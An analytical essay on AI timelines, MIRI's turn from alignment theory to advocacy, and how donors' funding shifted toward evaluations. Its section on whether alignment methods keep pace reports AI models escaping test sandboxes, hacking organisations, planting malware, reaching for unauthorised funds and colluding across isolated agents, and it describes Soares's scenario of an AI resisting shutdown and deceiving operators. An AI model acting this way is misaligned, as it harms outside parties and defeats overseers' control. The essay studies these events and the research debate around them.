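On those numbers, timelines alone are a weak reason to give up a ten-year programme. But only the ratio of L to m matters, so a 30-year programme with a nine-year median has the same 10% chance of finishing in time as a ten-year programme with a three-year median. MIRI's leaders presumably thought alignment would take that long, given how little progress they believed the field had made. They wrote that they already had short timelines before GPT-4, and that its abilities only made some of them more pessimistic.

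### How forecasts moved

Forecasts have since moved toward the bottom row and, by November 2026, past it. Lifland, whose median in 2022 was 25 to 30 years away, now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also includes Apollo board member Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was then 2030. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone, the automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

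In August 2026 the group estimated the date of the automated coder in three ways: from the speed-up AI gives programmers, from the leading AI company's revenue, and from METR's time horizons. For the first, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

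All three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and the AI Futures Project admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

Then in November METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. His conclusion was "We are running out of time." (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than a week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean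 AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
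| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

They also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

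These forecasts all rely on METR's heavily redacted report about one company, so they are not independent. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues couldn't say with confidence why the model had been wrong. Their dates also assume that nobody slows down on purpose, but by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety.

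The record of past forecasts still gives some reason to take short timelines seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

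If the median is about one year, a three-year programme has a one-in-eight chance of finishing in time. The argument for leaving theory for three-year projects would then also be an argument for leaving most of those projects.

### Several kinds of quick work

Short timelines are a reason to prefer quick work, but not a reason to prefer testing, safeguards or campaigning over the other two. Charbel-Raphaël's list of better uses of an hour includes interpretability and monitoring as well as policy. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues from short timelines that more people should work on the core problem of aligning superhuman systems, which is neither testing nor advocacy.

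Policy work isn't especially quick either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers over the most capable models were due to start in August 2026, more than five years later. If the median estimate of the time left is three years, a law that takes that long has about a 29% chance of taking effect in time. A treaty between rival powers could easily take longer.

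MIRI therefore can't justify campaigning on the grounds that it works quickly. A halt would make T larger and so improve the odds of every long programme, including the theory that MIRI stopped funding. MIRI admitted in 2024 that its policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. It also hoped that early groundwork would be useful if a smaller AI disaster alarmed governments, in which case laws might pass much faster than the AI Act did.

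Evaluations give results in weeks, but some of their benefits take longer. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because AI could suddenly start improving itself much faster. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish far more raw evidence now, but she expects that lasting safety will probably require common technical standards enforced internationally. If so, evaluators, like treaty campaigners, depend partly on international agreement.

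The arithmetic above also leaves out how much good the work would do in each possible future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) proposes multiplying the probability of each timeline by its "leverage", the good that work could do if that timeline came true. If there is a 10% chance of a long timeline but work there does nine times as much good, the long and short cases deserve equal weight. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence can't pin down a date, so people should spread their work across several possible dates. This advice still fits the November forecasts, since a 35–65% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 leaves a similar chance that it comes later.

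Some people even cite the shortage of time as a reason to do theory. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. It warns of a "limited window" for settling the basic architecture and norms of superintelligence, and wants precise definitions of safety before that window closes. Cryptographers turned vague ideas about secrecy into definitions that engineers could build on, and RESI hopes to do the same for AI.

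### Handing unfinished research to AI

Nesov replied to the timelines argument by saying that people needn't finish a programme themselves. If AI systems will soon do research, people can use an incomplete human agenda to direct them, and without one they would have to trust the AI's own judgement about what matters. L is then the time needed to set out the right questions. Nesov thought this was most relevant to agent foundations, the field MIRI left, because interpretability and control already have short-term uses.

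Commenters disagreed about who would hand research agendas to AI agents. Nikola Jurkovic thought the agents would pursue an agenda only if the companies running them respected it, so theorists should build their credibility and put off projects that need a lot of engineering. John Wentworth replied that competing companies would keep selling their best models, so theorists could direct the AI themselves. Lucas Teixeira doubted this, because companies own the computing power and would use it for their own research. Later events somewhat support Teixeira's view. By June 2026 the new nonprofit Resolution was warning that outsiders might wait a long time for access to some frontier models, and might need strong security to get it.

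Resolution is the largest attempt to act on Nesov's idea. Timaeus's leaders founded it with Geoffrey Irving and other researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, and they are planning on a two-to-three-year horizon. They argue that theory is easier to automate safely than experiments alone, because proofs help filter out false progress.

AI is much better at proofs than experts expected. According to Todd, the median respondent in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026 (Snider, 2026, *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*). Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in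 Mathematics*. The signatories object to the AI companies' conduct but also say that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes a case closer to alignment. Resolution had AI agents write a computer-checkable version of Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. Singular learning theory uses this theorem to calculate λ where the set of best solutions crosses itself or has a sharp corner. A researcher and several agents drew up a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote about 600,000 lines in roughly a week for an estimated $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend the theory. But the theorem dates from 1964, so the agents were working from a proof that people had already found.

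Several mathematicians and theorists doubt that proofs are the slow part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems took only a few pages once he had the preliminaries right. Resolution concedes that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that the best people still do this better than AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the hundreds of papers OpenAI had just released, but expected uses to follow once people understood the ideas. *Can we safely automate alignment research* sees most promise in work that experiments or formal methods can check, which it suggests could help automate the conceptual work safely.

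In a ten-year programme, deciding what to prove might take four years, and the proofs and experiments six. If AI did the proofs and experiments ten times faster, the programme would take 4.6 years. With a median of three years left, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 10% to 35%. Even if the proofs and experiments took no time, the chance would be only 40%.

The same AI systems also shorten T. If they speed up alignment research and AI development equally, L and m shrink together and the odds do not change. Snider accepts that the Riemann proof points to very short timelines, but thinks it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the world, because this leaves a period in which people can use it for safety work. A commenter replied that this helps only if there is a robust form of alignment to find. Resolution, whose programme depends on such a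 period, is "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming.

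## The view that technical solutions will not arrive in time

Someone can expect alignment research to fail even if dangerous AI is decades away, because the problem is hard and the field is solving it slowly. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares guessed in July 2022 that some of the research he respected most would need about a century at the pace of the previous decade. If dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving every year, a 100-year programme has a 10% chance of finishing first when the median arrival is 30 years away, and a 25% chance when it is 50 years away.

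MIRI changed its strategy in January 2024, partly because of this kind of pessimism. It argued that its own main research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed by 2020, and that most other researchers were not working on the core difficulty. It concluded that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment before somebody built smarter-than-human AI, and that research could succeed only if governments halted AI development to give it more time. MIRI also changed its strategy because the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected.

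### MIRI's failed research push

In the 2017 project, MIRI looked for a foundation for capable AI that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to the usual training of neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether to blame poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory.

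If MIRI executed a sound idea badly, its failure is little evidence that others would fail too. Outsiders can't judge whether the idea or the execution was at fault, because MIRI kept most of the work private, and some of its own staff still hoped to rescue the project. Soares also gave slow progress as one reason for stopping, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive, so his verdict depended partly on his view of timelines.

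In late 2025, in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien called the research push "absolutely the right bet", though he said it had produced "(essentially) nothing". He dated the push to 2020 and 2021 but presumably meant the same project. He thought much better of the Agent Foundations team, whose ideas he considered basic to later discussions of agency.

MIRI had started Agent Foundations research in 2013 as a separate programme, so the failure of the 2017 project was not evidence against the theorists MIRI parted with in 2024. The argument for parting with them has to be that they were moving too slowly, as Soares's guess of a century implies.

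### What Soares thinks the field is missing

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that at some point an AI system will become very good at things far outside its training, and that the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

He argues that nearly every task penalises false beliefs and bad planning, so many kinds of training lead to the same general competence. But competence is useful for any aim, and nothing comparable pulls an AI toward the aim its makers want. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't start eating and having sex in order to have more children, and they invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

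Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games. The AI follows instructions, lets operators remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so the company decides that alignment is easy. The AI's abilities then increase sharply. Accepting shutdown now gets in the way of almost anything it might be trying to achieve, and it starts to resist shutdown and deceive people.

Soares judged other people's research by whether it would still work after a leap in an AI's abilities. ARC planned to train a "reporter," a model that would reveal what a powerful AI believes. Soares objected that if the reporter's abilities don't leap as well, it will lose track of the AI's new concepts, and if they do, developers will have a second very capable AI to keep honest.

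Soares viewed interpretability more favorably, but thought it would solve the problem only if the tools still worked after the leap in capabilities, the AI's design happened to make it easy to redirect, and people understood it well enough to do so. He doubted all three. He agreed that John Wentworth's search for a common format that concepts might take in any mind was at least aimed at the right problem, but still expected it to fail.

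Soares wrote most of these criticisms as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them, and he had shown only a few of the dialogues to the researchers themselves. He also summarised his views without arguing for them in full. Anyone who expects AI abilities to grow gradually, with time to correct mistakes, has little reason to accept his ranking.

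MIRI's leaders also described the difficulty of alignment in different ways. Bourgon told US senators that it was solvable in principle but might take a "multi-generational" research effort. Soares had called it "flatly false" that he thought the problem was extraordinarily hard technically. He thought it was about as hard as mastering other scientific fields, but he forecast "death by problem not assailed" because almost nobody was trying.

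If neglect is the main obstacle, the natural remedy is to hire more people. Soares counted three to six people doing the research he had in mind and thought that if there were fifty, one of them might find the breakthrough. But MIRI parted with its theorists two years later.

### Whether anything could prove MIRI wrong

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the stories of doom in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are unfalsifiable. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and open it by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate.

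In 2022, Soares predicted that AI systems would keep improving on measures of alignment before a leap in capabilities that he called the "sharp left turn", and that this improvement would give people a false sense of security. He admitted that sceptics would therefore probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He said he would change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify those levels in advance.

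In 2025 Sabien said that current models were bearing out MIRI's predictions by showing deception, hacking and drives that nobody intended. But if good behaviour in today's models reveals little about what happens after a leap in ability, bad behaviour probably doesn't reveal much either. It is much better evidence for the more modest claim that developers can't yet reliably get AI systems to do what they intend.

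Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, objected that MIRI's story had hardly changed since 2008 although the technology had. In 2008 Yudkowsky was describing hand-coded programs, whereas today's systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She thought this might count against MIRI's conclusion. Sabien answered that how an AI is built had never been central to the argument. People can predict that a very strong chess program will win without being able to predict each of its moves. The comparison holds only if an advanced AI will be working against people, which Collier disputes.

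Some critics accept that alignment is hard but think MIRI is too sure of it. A LessWrong reader who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011 estimated about a 50% chance of catastrophe from failed alignment and about a 50% chance of catastrophe even if alignment succeeded. The combined chance is roughly 75%, counting the loss of most of the future's value as well as extinction. The reader thought this was more than enough to justify a pause, even without MIRI's near-certainty.

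A MIRI staff member replied in the same discussion that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that alignment won't be solved in time. Another reader thought relying on that premise was risky in practice, because if alignment research seemed to go well for a few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI might lose too much credibility to warn about anything else.

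### Whether alignment methods are keeping pace

The record for 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and the worst failures no longer happen only in staged tests such as Palisade's shutdown experiment. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised, hacked other companies, and compromised the data of another company's customer. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. One of those models put malware into a code repository and also tried to get at funds that nobody had authorised it to use.

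METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board. About 700 of them (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Their failures were not independent, because the agents influenced one another, but 58% is too large a share to blame on a few faulty runs.

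Executives at both companies describe a more hopeful trend. They say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they don't (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

A company could truthfully report better alignment with every release while the total harm from its models grew. Suppose a new model breaks the rules a tenth as often per task as the previous one, but customers give it thirty times as many tasks. The number of violations triples, and each may do more damage. Safety therefore depends on whether failures become rarer faster than use and abilities grow, which a developer's average score on a set of alignment tests doesn't show.

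Some of the strongest support for MIRI's pessimism comes from alignment researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who did alignment research at MIRI in 2020, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both are paid to improve these methods and do not gain professionally from calling them inadequate.

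Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he still considers the danger much lower than MIRI does.

Overseers may also be losing monitoring as a way to catch misbehaviour. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls it alarming that the company's Astra model is so hard to monitor. Pachocki expects AI to start improving itself within a few years. He hopes stronger models will help make their successors safe, but he wants companies to slow down and favours binding rules that would require them all to.

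Other researchers also think poorly of current methods but still expect a solution. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that supervising superhuman systems is an ordinary machine-learning problem that researchers can study experimentally as models improve, and it calls for a much larger research effort. Yoshua Bengio has grown more optimistic about a technical solution since he started LawZero, though nobody has yet shown that his design works in a system as capable as the leading ones.

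Soares's 2022 estimate of a century was also based on people doing the research at the speed they had managed so far, without much help from AI. The evidence so far supports MIRI's claim that alignment methods are behind, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they can't catch up.

### The dissent inside MIRI and the warning from outside

Lisa, the colleague who dissented in a note to the January 2024 update, did not dispute that MIRI's research had failed or that the rest of the field was missing the point. She argued from comparative advantage that an organisation should do what it is unusually good at, even if other work matters more, because other organisations can do that work. She implied that many groups could campaign but few could supply the technical arguments that regulators and AI companies lacked.

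She wanted MIRI to hire more experimental researchers and to use what it had learned from agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for safety standards. She thought the urgent open question was how to regulate AI by measurement and get the science right, and that MIRI should work on it for at least the next one to two years. She also thought it was important that some of this knowledge came from organisations other than the AI companies.

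Her case depends on MIRI having been better at research than at campaigning, which was debatable in January 2024. MIRI's largest research project had just produced almost nothing, while Yudkowsky could get an article into TIME. Like campaigning, the experimental work on standards that she proposed would have been new to most of MIRI's staff.

A commenter on the announcement wrote that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would put people off technical research. A LessWrong reader said that MIRI's "giving up" had already demoralised many motivated young people who might have worked on the problem. Another reader in that thread, who had also found the news demoralising, replied that MIRI should do what it thinks works and shouldn't pretend to have hope in order to keep others trying.

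McAleese's counts provide a rough test of the prediction about research. The number of technical staff grew even at the groups he named both times, so there was no general retreat from technical research. In agent foundations, where MIRI's opinion mattered most, the groups outside MIRI had about seven people in 2022 and eight in 2025. Either discouragement or a shortage of money for theory could explain why that part of the field barely grew.

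Another LessWrong reader thought MIRI had drawn too much from a small sample. By this reader's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them started from similar ideas. The reader argued that progress can look impossible when people merely have the wrong concepts, as when physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed that absolute rest must exist, until Einstein dropped the assumption. The reader wanted more people to develop their own approaches and worried about the growing push toward policy work.

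The example is a fair warning against certainty, but it is selective. Many problems that looked hopeless stayed unsolved for centuries, and nobody in 2024 could tell from the history of physics whether alignment would be one of them.

### Other conclusions from the same pessimism

In 2022 Soares was already pessimistic about his own research and almost everybody else's, but he concluded that "we're still going to need technical solutions" and asked for more people to attack the core problem. He thought the chance for AI teams to agree not to race had passed in about 2015. He also thought that good enough worldwide coordination would work but couldn't be achieved, and that officials wouldn't be able to tell real technical solutions from bad ones. By January 2024 MIRI had lost more of its hope in research, but it had also changed its mind about politics. If it hadn't, its greater pessimism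 would have been a reason to look for better research.

A temporary halt doesn't remove the need for research either. Gretta Duleba, who left MIRI on good terms near the beginning of 2026 and went back to technical work, points out in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that a permanent halt isn't the aim, so "we're going to need a technical alignment solution." Her reasons for the move were partly personal. After the book launch she had too little to do, and she had always been better suited to mathematical problems than to communication.

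The same pessimism can also justify evaluation. If no method reliably aligns a powerful AI, governments and companies need to know when a system has become powerful enough to be dangerous. A test that catches a model misbehaving may also persuade officials when an abstract argument would not. Lisa's position was close to this.

Soares's version of the argument supports capability tests much more than alignment tests. He expects models to do well on measures of alignment until their good behaviour collapses, so a good score would be worthless at best and might persuade a company to go ahead. Capability tests avoid this problem because they show how close a system is to the abilities that would make its aims matter. Someone who expects a sharp left turn therefore has good reason to fund METR's measurements but very little reason to be reassured when a model passes a test for scheming.

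## What funders would pay for

A nonprofit can only do work that someone will fund, whatever its staff think about timelines or how hard alignment is. If the field's main donors came to prefer tests of AI models, independent groups could have moved toward testing without losing faith in research. Most of the evidence for this concerns Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

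### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post of 25 October 2024, provides the figure that best supports this explanation. Of the $28 million in technical AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had listed so far that year, about $19 million, or 68%, was for evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Its grants for all other technical work had fallen steeply.

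| Year | Technical grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

On these numbers, the rest of the technical funding fell by 83% in two years.

The analysis took a few hours and used Open Philanthropy's public list of grants. It covered grants filed under risks from advanced AI, excluding policy grants, and sorted them by topic. Most were classified by name alone, and the post warns that there were definitely errors. Names are a poor guide to some grants. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Apollo Research $2,178,700 for "general support" when Apollo was working on capability evaluations, interpretability and governance, so any single label would be partly wrong. The analysis also leaves out a separate programme that pays for training and recruiting safety researchers.

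The data end about ten months into 2024, and the full-year projection seems to scale up the roughly $9 million of other grants listed by then. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the website did not yet show every grant approved that year, so the $28 million was too low to compare directly with earlier years.

Open Philanthropy's own figures for the full year look less extreme. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, by its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), puts 2024 spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million and total commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million. If the total includes the benchmarks, other technical safety research got about $25 million, which is 60% below the 2022 figure and 42% below the 2023 one. The comparison is rough, because Berger's categories may differ from the post's, and 2022 was the peak year, which makes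 any later fall look large. Even so, Open Philanthropy was spending much more on evaluations and much less on other technical work than before.

Spending on other technical work had already dropped by 30% in 2023, before the benchmark grants began. Open Philanthropy did not ask for benchmark proposals until that November. Berger said spending on technical work was low because the organisation had trouble hiring senior grantmakers and was disappointed with what its past technical grants had achieved. He thought in hindsight that it had been too slow to see how progress in AI was making technical research more valuable.

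Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, also blamed a shortage of grantmakers and said his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent proposals that were ready to fund. The shortage of grantmakers may have favoured benchmarks, because a public call for one kind of project lets a small staff compare many similar proposals at once.

### The calls for proposals

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy also requested proposals for benchmarks that measure how close AI agents are to doing consequential real-world tasks, because almost no existing benchmark was designed to measure the difficult, open-ended work that most professions involve. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project, over six months to two years. *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting* describes a broader companion request for work on what language models would soon be able to do.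 Ajeya Cotra, who then managed the technical grants, wrote a post about whether the two requests might speed up AI development.

A second call for evaluations, open until April 2025, offered $0.2 million to $5 million per project. Open Philanthropy wanted harder tests of abilities that could lead to a global catastrophe, better methods for predicting what models will be able to do, and ways for outside testers to keep their access as companies tighten security. It wanted benchmarks that would take world-class experts days to complete, and tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

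Open Philanthropy said it funded evaluations because companies and governments had started to depend on them. AI companies had promised to take specific precautions if their models reached certain abilities, and Open Philanthropy worried that the tests weren't good enough to show when that had happened. British and American government testers had already used some of the benchmarks from the 2023 call on new models.

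Many people who received this money had not been doing alignment research. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* reports a $547,452 grant for tests of the web-based work that software engineers, managers and accountants do. Another grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that some of these grants went to professors who build AI agents, so the money may have advanced AI capabilities. Such grants raise the share of "AI safety" money that goes to evaluations even if no alignment nonprofit changes its work.

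The two best-known nonprofit evaluators started before either call. According to *Criticism Thread*, Open Philanthropy's public grants to ARC, where METR began, totaled only $265,000 in 2021 and 2022, when it gave several other technical groups more than $1 million each. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, recalled that ARC had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a time because of a conflict of interest.

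Open Philanthropy gave Apollo, a new evaluator, $1,535,480 in startup funding in June 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes a group focused on interpretability as well as on detecting deception, so the donor wasn't paying for tests alone. It also gave Timaeus, a new theory group, two grants totalling $1,557,000, nearly the same as Apollo's first grant. Apollo's second grant later put it well ahead of Timaeus.

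### Why evaluations might appeal to donors

One forum commenter guessed that donors like to fund evaluations because evaluations produce something concrete, while theoretical research often produces nothing tangible and policy work often changes no policy. In the commenter's view, AI companies also like evaluations, so donors see the work they funded in use and stay on good terms with the companies.

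This is speculation about motives, but the part about visible results has some support. In his review of 2024, Berger reported that the British and American governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the new benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. A theory group can rarely show comparable results within a year. Timaeus, for instance, took more than a year from its founding to estimate λ in large models, and even that was only a step toward a useful result.

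Critics doubted that the visible results were worth paying for. The person who started that forum discussion argued that a new benchmark gives AI companies another score to raise, and that donors should be especially wary of funding tests that companies would build anyway. The 2024 grant analysis raised the concern that evaluations would give people a great understanding of how dangerous systems emerge without stopping anyone from building them. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker who replied thought that evidence of what models can do and how fast they are improving could persuade people to adopt safeguards that take time and money. If so, donors had a reason to like evaluations apart from the visible results.

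### MIRI's income

Funding is a poor explanation for the change at MIRI, the group that changed the most. MIRI held no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025. MIRI (2024) explained that large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraising unnecessary, and that cutting back its research in 2021 and 2022 had made the money last longer. It tries to keep at least two years' spending in reserve. It expected to fall below that level in 2024 as it built its policy and communications teams, but spent less than planned. MIRI therefore did not need a new grant to give up most of its research, hire writers and begin campaigning for a halt.

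MIRI also didn't know whether its old supporters would pay for the new work. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its staff were "highly uncertain about how much support to expect" before the December 2025 fundraiser, partly because the strategy had changed so much. MIRI raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, matched $1.6 million.

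At least some of MIRI's earlier donors kept supporting it after it changed strategy. Of the individual donations, 62% came from 155 previous donors and the rest from 195 new ones. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal, and soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Moskovitz's gift came about two years after MIRI announced its new strategy, so it can explain why MIRI is now able to expand but not why it changed course.

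A group trying to please the field's largest donor is unlikely to have campaigned bluntly for a worldwide halt, as MIRI did, and advocates were complaining at the time that they couldn't get money. Still, reserves only postpone the need for donors, and MIRI might have guessed in 2024 what donors would want by 2026.

### The complaint that donors neglected advocacy

The Center for AI Policy spent two years lobbying the US Congress for strong AI safety legislation, including a licensing system with independent audits of AI models. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby freely. It announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was closing because it had run out of funding. It stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

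Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, criticized the donors in a seven-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that the field already had a dozen good policy ideas but hardly anyone to draft them as bills and persuade legislators to pass them.

Green-Lowe blamed the people who choose the grants. On the donors' AI safety teams, he counted four people with academic backgrounds for every political advocate and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruist movement. He had previously run competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges used published scoring rules and applicants could see why they had won or lost. The AI safety donors gave him no scores. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy praised his group's thinking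 on policy and mentioned an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, but didn't define that standard. He argued that without written criteria, grantmakers who are comfortable with research will tend to favour it without noticing.

A former colleague of his estimated that direct lobbying received about 2.5% of AI safety money, perhaps $20 million of $800 million a year. The colleague thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%, because donors don't publish all their grants. The estimate leaves out most public campaigning, such as MIRI's book.

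Both of them had just lost an organisation for lack of money, so they had reason to look for faults in the donors. The colleague also found faults in the group itself. It had hired too quickly, some staff didn't suit their jobs, and two founding members left early after disagreements about direction. People who knew the donors told the colleague that these problems, rather than a general dislike of advocacy, probably explained the lack of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the Center for AI Policy and several other lobbying groups, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large gift to another, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Donors also had a defensible reason to be selective, since clumsy lobbying can make a subject partisan or lock in a bad law for decades.

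Responding to complaints in *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk from AI. He wanted people who expect extinction to say so loudly. But he thought most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the EU's code of practice, came from dozens of people working for years out of public view. A grantmaker who thinks this would fund advisers before campaigners.

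Muehlhauser was also replying to a narrower charge, that his organisation wouldn't support policy work on the political right. He confirmed that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, had declined to fund some kinds of it. He said this hardly mattered because other donors had millions available and too few promising groups to fund. Habryka disagreed. He estimated that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influences came from Good Ventures. He argued that founders who know what the main donor won't pay for are less likely to start such a group, which would make donors partly responsible for the shortage.

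Donors were mostly reluctant to pay for campaigning, which makes it hard to argue that they paid the field to start it. Their preferences seem to better explain what kind of policy work grew. Donors who were comfortable with research paid for policy research, and lobbyists had to compete for the remaining money.

### Money for theory

Money was available for foundational research in early 2025, which is evidence against the idea that donors pushed people out of it. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, with more available for good proposals. Most of its 21 research areas were experiments on language models, such as attempts to make a model misbehave or to catch it pretending to be aligned. But the list also included theoretical work on why models generalise as they do and how their internal structure develops during training,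 which is close to what Timaeus does. Proposals for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence were also welcome.

The donor starred eight areas as favourites, and only one of them, a method for estimating how often a model will do something very rare and harmful, is close to theory. It warned that three other areas would face a high bar: new approaches to superintelligence, conceptual research on the risks, and new designs for more transparent models. It admitted that the list was biased toward subjects its grant evaluators already knew. Green-Lowe complained of the same bias in governance grants.

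Two benchmark programmes and a $40 million call all came from one donor. Another source of money is the Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and later reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects use mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. In one, economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how the design of incentives and of an AI system's memory could help control it. In another, physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution,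 so that developers could predict which of several solutions a network will learn.

The project had more than 800 applicants for 60 places, so many researchers were willing to do alignment work if somebody paid for it. Many of them had presumably never belonged to an AI safety group, and its money arrived in 2025, too late for anyone who had given up on theory in 2023 or 2024.

### What donors paid for in 2025 and 2026

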